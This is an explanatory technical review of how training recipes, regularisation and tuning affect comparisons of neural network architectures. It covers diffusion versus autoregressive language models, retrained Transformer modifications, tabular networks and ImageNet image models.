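| Model and weight decay | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
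| Autoregressive, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

"Strong" weight decay means 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two. At 257 million parameters, diffusion led by 0.28 with the usual weight decay, but the autoregressive model led by 0.06 with strong weight decay.

The diffusion models also needed more weight decay. With weight decay at 0.1, the largest model did worse than the medium-sized one and reached its lowest loss on pass 141 of a planned 500, a sign of overfitting. With strong weight decay, the largest model did best.

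The two kinds of model were still not tuned equally. Xu and colleagues tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay together for the strongly regularised autoregressive models. For the diffusion models, they used the resulting weight decay and kept the other settings from Prabhudesai and colleagues. The autoregressive model's improvement from 3.88 to 3.42 reflects more than the change in weight decay, since its learning rate also rose from 0.0002 to 0.001 and its number of passes from 8 to 16.

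The strong weight decay of 1.6 also affected the two models differently. The middle-sized diffusion model's learning rate was a fifth of the autoregressive model's, so under the usual form of AdamW each step shrank its weights a fifth as much, but its full schedule had about 16 times as many steps. Nobody knows how close 1.6 is to the best value for the diffusion model, and a separate search might lower its loss further. That search would take much more compute than the autoregressive one, because the diffusion runs took 500 passes over the data, while each autoregressive run in the search for this size took 8 to 32.

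Xu and colleagues reported each diffusion model's lowest validation loss at any point in training but each autoregressive model's final loss, which slightly favoured diffusion.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model with the same data, optimiser, batch size and number of steps. The autoregressive model learned faster and overfitted earlier, so any single training length would suit one model better than the other.

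### Why the diffusion loss is an upper bound

The two models' losses measure slightly different things, so the autoregressive model's lead of 0.06 doesn't show that it is better. An autoregressive model's loss is based on the negative logarithm of a text's exact probability, which is the product of its token probabilities.

A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many different orders, and each order may give it a different probability. If the model picks its order at random, its true probability of producing the text is the average over all orders. There are too many orders to calculate this average, so researchers instead average the negative logarithms over randomly masked versions of the text. The average of the negative logarithms is never lower than the negative logarithm of the average.

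Suppose a short text can be filled in two orders, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. The true probability is their average, 0.125, which has a negative logarithm of 2.08. The reported loss instead averages the two separate negative logarithms, 1.61 and 3.00, giving 2.30, which is 0.22 too high. The reported loss matches the true value only when every order gives the same probability.

The middle-sized diffusion model's true loss is therefore at most 3.60 with a weight decay of 0.1, so its lead over the autoregressive model's 3.88 was real and may have been larger than it looked. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's true loss is at most 3.48 and could be below the autoregressive model's 3.42, so Xu and colleagues call the two comparable. Their retest removes the evidence that diffusion is better at these sizes, but it can't show which model is better.

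It also leaves open what happens in larger models. Ni and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, but relied mainly on benchmark accuracy, which they found could keep improving after validation loss started to rise. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that stronger regularisation would also raise an autoregressive model's accuracy, but those results come from a single model size.

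### What masking adds to strong weight decay

Xu and colleagues tested whether masking still helps an autoregressive model that already has enough weight decay. They added a second term to its loss, computed on a copy of the text with up to half of the tokens masked, and kept the architecture, weight decay and all other settings the same.

On 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with each of five seeds. The average reduction grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. However, it needs extra compute because the network processes every batch twice.

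A similar method looks much more effective against a weaker baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) trained an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters on 75 million unique tokens. They replaced some input tokens with random ones, reversed some texts and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. Together, these changes lowered the loss from 4.015 to 3.805.

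That gain of 0.21 is about seven times the largest average gain from masking in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The methods and datasets differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the baseline. But Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, whereas Xu and colleagues' best value for a model and dataset of similar size was 0.8. A baseline with so little weight decay overfits badly, so any new form of regularisation has much more room to improve it. Chen and colleagues' method might still help once the weight decay is tuned, but the gain would probably be smaller.

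### Plain networks on tabular data

Regularisation has also been central to a long dispute over tabular data, such as customer records or laboratory measurements arranged in rows and columns. For years, the best methods were usually gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Researchers designed specialised neural networks to compete with boosted trees.

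In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) kept the network plain, using multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers), and tuned the regularisation instead. For each of 40 datasets, an automatic search chose which of 13 regularisation methods to apply and how strongly.

The plain networks significantly outperformed recent specialised ones, and also beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method. So if a specialised network beats a poorly regularised plain one, that is weak evidence for the specialised architecture. The result doesn't show that plain layers are the best design, though. Testing that would require giving the specialised networks the same search over all 13 regularisation methods.

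In 2022, researchers who tuned both decision trees and neural networks still found trees ahead on medium-sized datasets. By 2025, results were more favourable to neural networks. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million training runs. Two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, matched or beat boosted trees, as did pretrained models on small datasets.

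TabM and RealMLP both build on the multilayer perceptron, which supports Kadra and colleagues' view that researchers had underrated plain networks. But both change more than the regularisation. TabM, for instance, trains a kind of ensemble inside one network, so its success can't be credited to better regularisation alone. The ranking is also provisional, because *TabArena* is designed to take in new models and datasets over time.

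## How many proposed changes to the Transformer survive retraining under one recipe?

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer since its introduction in 2017. Two large studies, from 2021 and 2026, retrained dozens of modified Transformers under a shared recipe. Both found that most of the changes didn't help.

A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step scores how relevant each token is to the current one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the network combines information from the tokens in those proportions. For example, scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 give weights of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. A residual connection adds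 each step's output to its input, and a normalisation step keeps the vectors at a stable size. Most proposed changes alter one of these parts.

### The 2021 study

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 modifications in one Google codebase, Mesh TensorFlow. Their baseline had about 223 million parameters, with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. They pretrained each network on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each design from scratch on English–German translation, where the baseline slightly beat the published score of a similar-sized Transformer.

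Narang and colleagues trained all the networks with the same hyperparameters, though a few variants needed a different optimiser. They used no regularisation in pretraining and a dropout rate of 0.1 in fine-tuning, where the datasets were much smaller. Using the same dropout rate for every network may have lowered the performance of the largest, which had about five times the baseline's parameters.

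They tried to match each variant to the baseline on either parameters or operations, but some differed a lot on the other measure:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations relative to baseline | Final pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layers | 223 | 1 | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 1 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 1.5 | 1.821 |
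| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.1 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 0.9 | 1.863 |
| Funnel Transformer | 223 | 0.2 | 1.918 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 3.6 | 2.053 |

Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Five of those gains were 0.011 or smaller, and each final loss comes from a single run, so these five gains could easily be due to chance.

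The other ten gains include five versions of the gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input together. SwiGLU was the best of the five. Narang and colleagues also trained every network five times for an eighth of the full training length. SwiGLU's average loss in these runs was 2.127 and the baseline's was 2.182. The standard deviations were 0.005 or less, so variation between runs doesn't explain the difference.

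RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, lowered the loss and made training about 5 per cent faster. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes how the network computes its final predictions, made training about 36 per cent slower. The remaining three gains came from two mixture-of-experts networks and a related design, all with many more parameters than the baseline.

### Did the codebase favour its own inventions?

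Narang and colleagues noticed that several of the successful designs came from the codebase used for the test. These were the Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts network and some versions of the Synthesizer, which replaces ordinary attention with learned patterns or adds them to it. Narang and colleagues suggest that a change's success may depend on details of its original implementation, and advise researchers to try new ideas in several unrelated codebases.

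The pretraining results give only weak support for this codebase effect. The two mixture-of-experts networks had three and five times as many parameters as the baseline, which could explain their gains. The two best Synthesizers lowered the final loss by just 0.010, even with 9 and 31 per cent more parameters. In the repeated short runs, their losses were 2.180 and 2.186, about the same as the baseline's 2.182. Synthesizers that replaced attention entirely did much worse.

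Some of the researchers were testing their own inventions. William Fedus and Noam Shazeer had helped design the Switch Transformer, Shazeer had proposed SwiGLU, and Yi Tay had helped design the Synthesizer. Zhenzhong Lan had co-written the paper on sharing one set of weights across all layers, yet networks built that way were among the worst in the study.

Mistakes in the new code could also have made other researchers' techniques look bad. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their implementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

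### Could tuning rescue the Universal Transformer?

Under the shared settings, the Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer's weights, had a loss of 2.40 after the short training run, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Narang and colleagues then tried 25 other configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the model's width, the learning-rate schedule and some of the network's internal functions.

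Only two of the 25 settings beat the original. The better one reached a loss of 2.265, closing about 62 per cent of the gap to the baseline, by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger. These changes remove most of what distinguishes the design.

The Universal Transformer result supports both sides of the argument about tuning. The shared recipe had made the model look much worse than it could be, but after moderate tuning it still trailed a baseline that got no extra tuning in the experiment. This evidence also comes from only one design, which Narang and colleagues chose partly because it had many hyperparameters to adjust.

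### The 2026 study

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated the exercise with a newer set of changes. The paper lists 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, three combine two changes.

Each network had about 1.2 billion parameters and used almost exactly the same compute per step. All trained with the same optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and data, with no tuning for individual methods. Zhao and colleagues report training on 23 billion tokens, but their stated batch size and number of steps multiply to 46 billion. They judged the networks by average accuracy on 12 tasks, including reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and school science.

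The baseline's three training runs, each with a different seed, scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, with a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. Most of the modified networks had only one training run. Each of their results is expressed as a z-score, which is the difference from the baseline's mean divided by this standard deviation. For example, the first run of Softpick, a replacement for softmax, scored 49.22, which gives a z-score of 0.93/0.208 = 4.47.

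Six modifications had z-scores above 2, six had z-scores below −2 and seven fell in between. Testing 19 modifications makes it more likely that at least one will appear to succeed by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the modification has no effect. Softpick and HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalisation steps, remained significantly better than the baseline after the correction. Five modifications were significantly worse.

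### Do the two improvements hold up?

These tests treat the baseline's mean and standard deviation as known, but both are estimated from only three runs. If scores are normally distributed, three runs have a 22 per cent chance of giving a standard deviation less than half the true one.

For a single new run, the correct test has to include the uncertainty in the baseline's mean. This raises the variance of the difference from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/3), so the test statistic becomes

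t = z / √(4/3)

The p-value then comes from a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which allows for the poorly known standard deviation. The results are much weaker:

| Modification | Change in accuracy (points) | z | Corrected p, Zhao and colleagues | p from the t test | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | 4.47 | 0.00015 | 0.06 | 1 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | 3.19 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 1 |
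| LayerScale | −0.9 | −4.42 | 0.00018 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.0 | −9.79 | below 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| Attention residuals | −6.1 | −29.47 | below 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| SSMax | −6.2 | −29.94 | below 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −77.68 | below 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

Only the three largest failures remain significant after correction. The looser rule of counting any z-score beyond 2 is particularly unreliable here, because a modification with no effect would cross that threshold about 23 per cent of the time. Among 19 such modifications, about four would appear to have an effect.

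The evidence for Softpick is stronger than its single-run result suggests, because Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds. The second and third runs scored 49.05 and 49.31, so the first run's score was not just luck. Comparing its three runs with the baseline's three gives p = 0.005, or 0.10 after multiplying by 19.

That comparison estimates the noise separately for each network. Zhao and colleagues also ran a third network, with a modification called QK-Norm, three times. If all three networks are equally noisy, pooling their standard deviations gives a better estimate of the noise and lowers Softpick's p-value to about 0.0006, or 0.01 after correction. HybridNorm, with only one run, would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.25. So Softpick's gain at this size is probably real, but HybridNorm's is uncertain.

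The noise may be larger than Zhao and colleagues measured. They say in one place that the seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, but in another that the order stayed fixed. If it did, their standard deviation leaves out the variation caused by data order.

### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters with the same recipe. Three of the modified networks diverged, meaning training broke down and produced invalid numbers. One was HybridNorm, which diverged with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation after the feed-forward step, which is known to make deep networks unstable.

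All seven of the promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination of QK-Norm with GeGLU, another gated feed-forward layer, rose to first.

Those seven gains are not independent, because they were all measured against a single baseline run. Their average grew from 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger one. The modifications may help more in larger models, but an unlucky baseline run would also raise all seven gains. Two more baseline runs would have helped to separate these explanations.

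### When a similar loss hides a large drop in accuracy

Narang and colleagues found that networks with a lower pretraining loss generally did better after fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.87 for language understanding and 0.69 for question answering. One of the large exceptions was a network with transparent attention, which adds weighted connections across layers. Its pretraining loss was only 2 per cent above the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on language understanding against the baseline's 71.7.

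Zhao and colleagues found even more striking cases among networks that they tested without fine-tuning:

| Network | Validation loss | Average accuracy on 12 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8 |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2 |

Sigmoid attention scores each token separately instead of making the weights sum to one. Its loss was only 0.06 above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower, a problem that comparing losses alone would have missed.

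Small differences in loss also didn't reliably indicate differences in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, its loss changed by 0.015, more than the improvement from either QK-Norm or Softpick, but its average accuracy changed by only 0.01 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute sigmoid attention's failure to its inability to concentrate on a single token. They cite LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42 per cent to almost zero, and report losses of only 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. But these results would lower the average across all 12 tasks by at most 10.8 points, not 16.

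The average suggests a broader failure, because random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks and a score of zero on LAMBADA would give about 31 or 32 per cent. The sigmoid network scored 32.2 per cent with 1.2 billion parameters and 31.9 with 3 billion, so it did little better than guessing. The network with attention residuals scored 10 points higher despite a much worse loss.

A mismatch in text length could explain the gap between sigmoid attention's loss and its accuracy. The study's version of sigmoid attention divides its weights by the sequence length, n. Training and validation used sequences of 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter. If the software used the actual length during the tests, a 100-token question would have made the weights about ten times larger than in training. SSMax, which had the other large gap, also has a factor that depends on n. Measuring both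 networks' loss on short texts would show whether length was the problem.

### Were these the methods their inventors proposed?

The sigmoid attention in the 2026 study differs from the version its inventors recommend. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, compute each weight as

weight = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + b)), with b starting at −log n

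where x is the attention score. Zhao and colleagues started b at zero and divided the result by n instead. The two formulas behave very differently for high scores. With n = 1,024 and a score of 10, the recommended version gives a weight of 0.96, so one token can dominate. The tested version gives 0.001, and no score can make the weight any larger than 1/1,024 while b stays fixed.

The Tencent result is poor evidence against sigmoid attention as Ramapuram and colleagues designed it. They had warned that an earlier version that divided by n performed worse than expected without a suitable starting value for b and an added component, LayerScale. With their own settings, a sigmoid network with 1 billion parameters scored 59.7 per cent on LAMBADA, against 58.4 for softmax, and averaged 49.5 over all the tasks, against 49.4. On longer sequences it was slightly unstable and fell a point behind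 until they added another normalisation layer.

The study's best result has a similar problem. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define their function as

softpick(x)ᵢ = max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted 1/n from each softmax weight and replaced negative results with zero. For the scores 2, 0.5 and −1, the original function gives weights of 0.83, 0.08 and 0, while the one they tested gives 0.45, 0 and 0.

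The most successful modification in the 2026 study is a different function from the Softpick that Zuhri and colleagues proposed. The original did less well in their own experiments. It matched softmax in a network with 340 million parameters but did worse on every benchmark in one with 1.8 billion, scoring 5.9 points lower on LAMBADA. Zuhri and colleagues had reused the softmax network's hyperparameters and acknowledge that Softpick doesn't yet scale reliably under that recipe. They also found that about 21 per cent of the larger network's attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights, produced almost no output.

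Zhao and colleagues simplified other methods to fit their code. Hyper-connections replace the single residual connection with several parallel streams and mix them both before and after each step. The tested version had two streams and mixed them only after each step. Selective attention normally builds up a record across layers of which tokens to ignore, but the tested version started a new one in each layer. Zhao and colleagues disclose these changes in an appendix, and the changes may have caused some of the failures.

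### Does a shared recipe favour the established design?

Even a faithfully implemented change can do badly if the training recipe doesn't suit it. Both studies used recipes that researchers had developed for networks close to the baseline, so the baseline benefited from years of earlier tuning.

Narang and colleagues defend their fixed settings by arguing that a useful change should work without special hyperparameters. This is reasonable for people who train large models and can't run a new hyperparameter search for every idea. A change that needs careful tuning is less valuable to them, even if it could eventually do better.

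They also argue that if hyperparameters were the main problem, a few of the modifications should have happened to suit the shared settings. That argument is weaker, because some modifications are more likely to suit those settings than others. A minor change, such as a new activation function, probably leaves the best settings close to the baseline's, while a very different network may need very different settings. An untuned recipe would then favour minor changes even if the larger ones had just as much potential, and most of the changes that succeeded in 2021 were minor.

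The same problem affects the test at 3 billion parameters, which kept the smaller model's learning rate. The best learning rate usually falls as networks grow, so a lower one might have kept HybridNorm stable. Zhao and colleagues accept that retuning could stabilize the networks that diverged, and claim only that those networks don't train under the shared recipe.

They chose not to tune each method because they thought it would bring back the unfairness they were trying to remove. Tuning every method equally would avoid that, but it would take a lot of compute. Each of their smaller runs took about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators, so trying ten settings for each of the 20 networks would take 3,200 hours, or about 133 days, on one machine.

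### Which changes did developers adopt?

Some of the changes that succeeded in 2021 are now standard. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm. SwiGLU and newer ways of representing word order have also become common. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka describes these changes as refinements of a design that has stayed structurally similar since 2019.

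*Instella* (2025), a report on an open 3-billion-parameter model, explains these choices by citing earlier findings that RMSNorm makes training more stable and that SwiGLU performs better than older activation functions. Mixture-of-experts designs have also spread, and account for most of the models from late 2026 in Raschka's online catalogue, *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

The baseline in the 2026 study already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so newer modifications had to improve on a stronger network than the 2021 baseline.

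QK-Norm is the best example of a newer change that did well in retraining and is also widely used. It rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them. Zhao and colleagues ran it with three seeds at 1.2 billion parameters and found a gain with p = 0.015 before correction. It came second at 3 billion parameters. Many of the models in Raschka's catalogue use it.

Developers have also adopted ideas that failed under the shared recipes, usually in a modified form:

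| Idea | Result under a shared recipe | Use in models released or announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating layers with the same weights | The Universal Transformer had a much higher loss | GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, and Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 layers three times |
| Hyper-connections | 2.0 points below the baseline, then diverged at 3 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4-Pro and Tencent's Hy4 use modified versions |
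| Attention residuals | 6.1 points below the baseline | Kimi K3 applies them between groups of layers |

The failed test of hyper-connections can be reconciled with their later adoption. *mHC*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the original method improved performance but made training severely unstable. Its remedy restricts how the parallel streams can mix. Raschka notes that the developers tested this version in models of up to 27 billion parameters before DeepSeek used it. The divergence that Zhao and colleagues saw is consistent with the instability that *mHC* reports, although they tested a simplified version of the method.

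Adoption shows that a change can work in a large model, but not that it beats a well-tuned baseline. Developers alter many things between releases, and Türkoğlu found that their reports usually lack a matched comparison for a new feature. Repeated layers may have returned because of better designs, larger models or different recipes, and only a new comparison of retrained models could separate these causes.

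## How much of the progress in image models came from better training?

Better training explains much of the accuracy that researchers had credited to new image networks. It accounts for at least half of the gap between ResNet-50, a widely used older network, and a newer transformer trained for equally long. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

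### Searched architectures against random ones

Architecture search, which Zoph and Le used to design the NAS cell, looks for a good network automatically. Each search method has a search space, the set of networks it can choose from, and a recipe for training the network it picks. A high score can come from the search itself, the search space or the training recipe.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight architecture search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight networks found by the search and eight drawn at random from the same space, using the same recipe for both. On CIFAR-10, the best method beat its random networks by an average of only 0.69 points. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks did worse than the random ones.

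They then trained eight random networks from a popular search space on CIFAR-10 under ten recipes. The simplest recipe used 600 passes over the data and no extras. The most advanced used 1,500 passes, stronger augmentation and regularisation, and wider layers. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between these two recipes. With the advanced recipe, one random network reached 98.15 per cent, 0.25 points below the best published result.

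Comparing 3 points with 0.69 exaggerates the importance of the recipe, because 3 points is the gap between the worst and best recipes, while 0.69 is the gap between an average network and a searched one. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks with a single recipe, accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, a spread of 1.38 points. The 3-point gap also includes the effect of widening the layers, which is partly a change in architecture. The recipe still mattered more, but by a factor closer to two than to four.

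The networks in that space were also unusually alike, because its designers had excluded most poor choices. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested their own search method, TuNAS, on ImageNet with three larger spaces. All the networks within a space ran at about the same speed.

| Search space | Possible networks | Average random network (%) | Best of 50 random networks (%) | TuNAS (%) |
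|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| Enlarged ProxylessNAS | 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

TuNAS beat the average random network by 2.2 to 4.9 points. It also beat the best of 50 random networks, although training those 50 took more compute than the search. Architecture therefore matters a good deal when the candidates differ enough.

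Bender and colleagues also retrained published networks for mobile phones. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, which was designed by hand, rose from 72.0 to 73.3 per cent. MnasNet-B1, found by an earlier search, stayed at 74.5, so its lead over MobileNetV2 fell from 2.5 points to 1.2. ProxylessNAS, another searched network, rose from 74.6 to 74.9, and its lead fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Better training of the old baseline thus removed about half of MnasNet-B1's lead and two fifths of ProxylessNAS's. MobileNetV2 runs about 9 per cent faster than the other two, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

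All the networks shared the same hyperparameters except the dropout rate of the final layer. Tuning the learning rate and dropout separately for each network did not improve the results further.

### Retraining ResNet-50

ResNet-50, from 2015, is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Researchers kept using it as a baseline long after training recipes had improved. Its usual ImageNet score of 76.1 per cent comes from a stored model in the PyTorch library. Stored scores also proved a poor baseline when Vysyaraju and colleagues retrained networks from a model zoo.

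Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, searched for better ways to train ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, retrained it with a recipe close to those of recent vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. The table compares the library's recipe with the two new ones that last 300 passes:

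| Setting | PyTorch | Liu and colleagues | Wightman and colleagues, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 90 | 300 | 300 |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW | LAMB |
| Learning rate | Falls in steps | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly |
| Batch size | 256 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | Also distortions, mixed images and erased patches | Also distortions and mixed images |
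| Other regularisation | None | Stochastic depth, label smoothing | Stochastic depth |
| Accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

None of the three uses ordinary dropout. Stochastic depth, a related method, randomly skips whole blocks of layers during training. Label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than full confidence to the correct class.

A2 also changes the loss. Two of its augmentations combine a pair of training images, by blending them or by pasting part of one into the other. With the usual loss, the network would learn to divide its confidence between, say, a dog and a cat. Wightman and colleagues instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and count both animals as fully present. With the learning rate and weight decay adjusted for each loss, the new loss scored about half a point higher.

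Longer training explains only part of the progress. A shorter recipe, A3, reached 78.1 per cent accuracy in 100 passes over the training data, even though it trained on smaller images, while the longest, A1, reached 80.4 per cent in 600. Lowering the learning rate alone, from 0.005 to 0.002 in A2, reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

### How much of the gap each recipe removes

Swin-T, a vision transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, scores 81.3 per cent, 5.2 points above the usual ResNet-50 figure. Liu and colleagues' convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, scores 82.0 per cent, 5.9 points above ResNet-50. The share of each gap that a training recipe removes is ResNet-50's improvement under that recipe divided by the gap.

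| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes | Accuracy (%) | Share of gap to Swin-T removed | Share of gap to ConvNeXt-T removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 100 | 78.1 | 38% | 34% |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 78.8 | 52% | 46% |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8 | 71% | 63% |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4 | 83% | 73% |

The newer networks also trained for 300 passes, so the fairest estimates for Swin-T are 52 and 71 per cent. The A1 figures are probably too high, because Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T might also have improved with 600 passes. Both networks do about 10 per cent more computation per image than ResNet-50, so some of the remaining gap may come from size rather than better design.

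The result was similar for larger networks. Liu and colleagues' recipe raised ResNet-200's score from 78.2 to 81.1 per cent, closing about 55 per cent of its gap to Swin-B, a larger transformer that scored 83.5 per cent.

These calculations improve only the old network. Wightman and colleagues also trained many other networks with A1, without adjusting it for any of them:

| Network | Earlier score (%) | Score with A1 (%) | Earlier lead over ResNet-50 | Lead with A1 |
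|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3 | 80.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 79.4 | 81.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B | 81.8 | 80.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The first three are modified versions of ResNet-50, and most of their apparent advantage over it disappeared. SE-ResNet-50 fell behind ResNet-50 under A1 but led it by 0.3 points under A2, so the two are about equal. RegNetY-4GF kept a third of its lead.

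ViT-B, a much larger vision transformer, lost 1.4 points under A1. Wightman and colleagues had tuned A1 for ResNet-50, and it probably regularises a network as large as ViT-B too little. The tie with ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of how well ViT-B can perform.

### ResNet-50 against a vision transformer

To show how much the training recipe matters, Wightman and colleagues tuned a second one for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with roughly as many parameters as ResNet-50. Both recipes used 300 passes over the training data and the same batch size.

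| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 (%) | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are trained with the same recipe, the network the recipe was designed for scores higher, by more than the usual variation between seeds. When each network is trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. Its published score of 79.8 is 3.7 points above ResNet-50's 76.1, so tuning both networks removes about 86 per cent of that lead.

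The results differ slightly on ImageNet-V2, a second set of test images. DeiT-S led under both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points, and ResNet-50 scored 67.9 per cent with either. On the usual images, ResNet-50 gained 0.7 points from its own recipe, but this may partly reflect tuning to those images, since researchers commonly use ImageNet's validation set both to choose settings and to report results.

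### Did attention explain the rest?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 was still 2.5 points behind Swin-T after the training recipe changed. They then altered ResNet-50's architecture step by step to resemble Swin-T, without adding attention. They kept the recipe fixed and averaged each result over three seeds.

The largest gain, about 1 point, came from filtering each channel of the image data separately and widening the network. Enlarging the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 and removing most of the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, each added about 0.7 points. Using separate layers to shrink the image added 0.5. The resulting network, ConvNeXt-T, beat Swin-T by 0.7 points with almost the same amount of computation.

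Of the 5.9-point improvement from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, the training recipe contributed 2.7 points and the architecture 3.2. The architecture clearly mattered, but attention wasn't necessary. If the baseline were instead the 79.8 per cent that ResNet-50 reached with the A2 recipe, the architecture would account for only 2.2 points. Some of the architectural changes may have helped mainly because they made the network more like transformers, for which other researchers had developed the recipe used with ConvNeXt.

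Other comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers have measured more than ImageNet accuracy. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a transformer, with the same recipe. According to this review, the transformer's apparent advantage against adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network, disappeared. DeiT-S was still better on corrupted, unusual or restyled images, which Bai and colleagues attributed to attention.

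Conwell and colleagues (2024) studied how well networks predict activity in the human visual system. They found little difference between the two designs under matched training, according to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026). The training objective and the training images mattered more.

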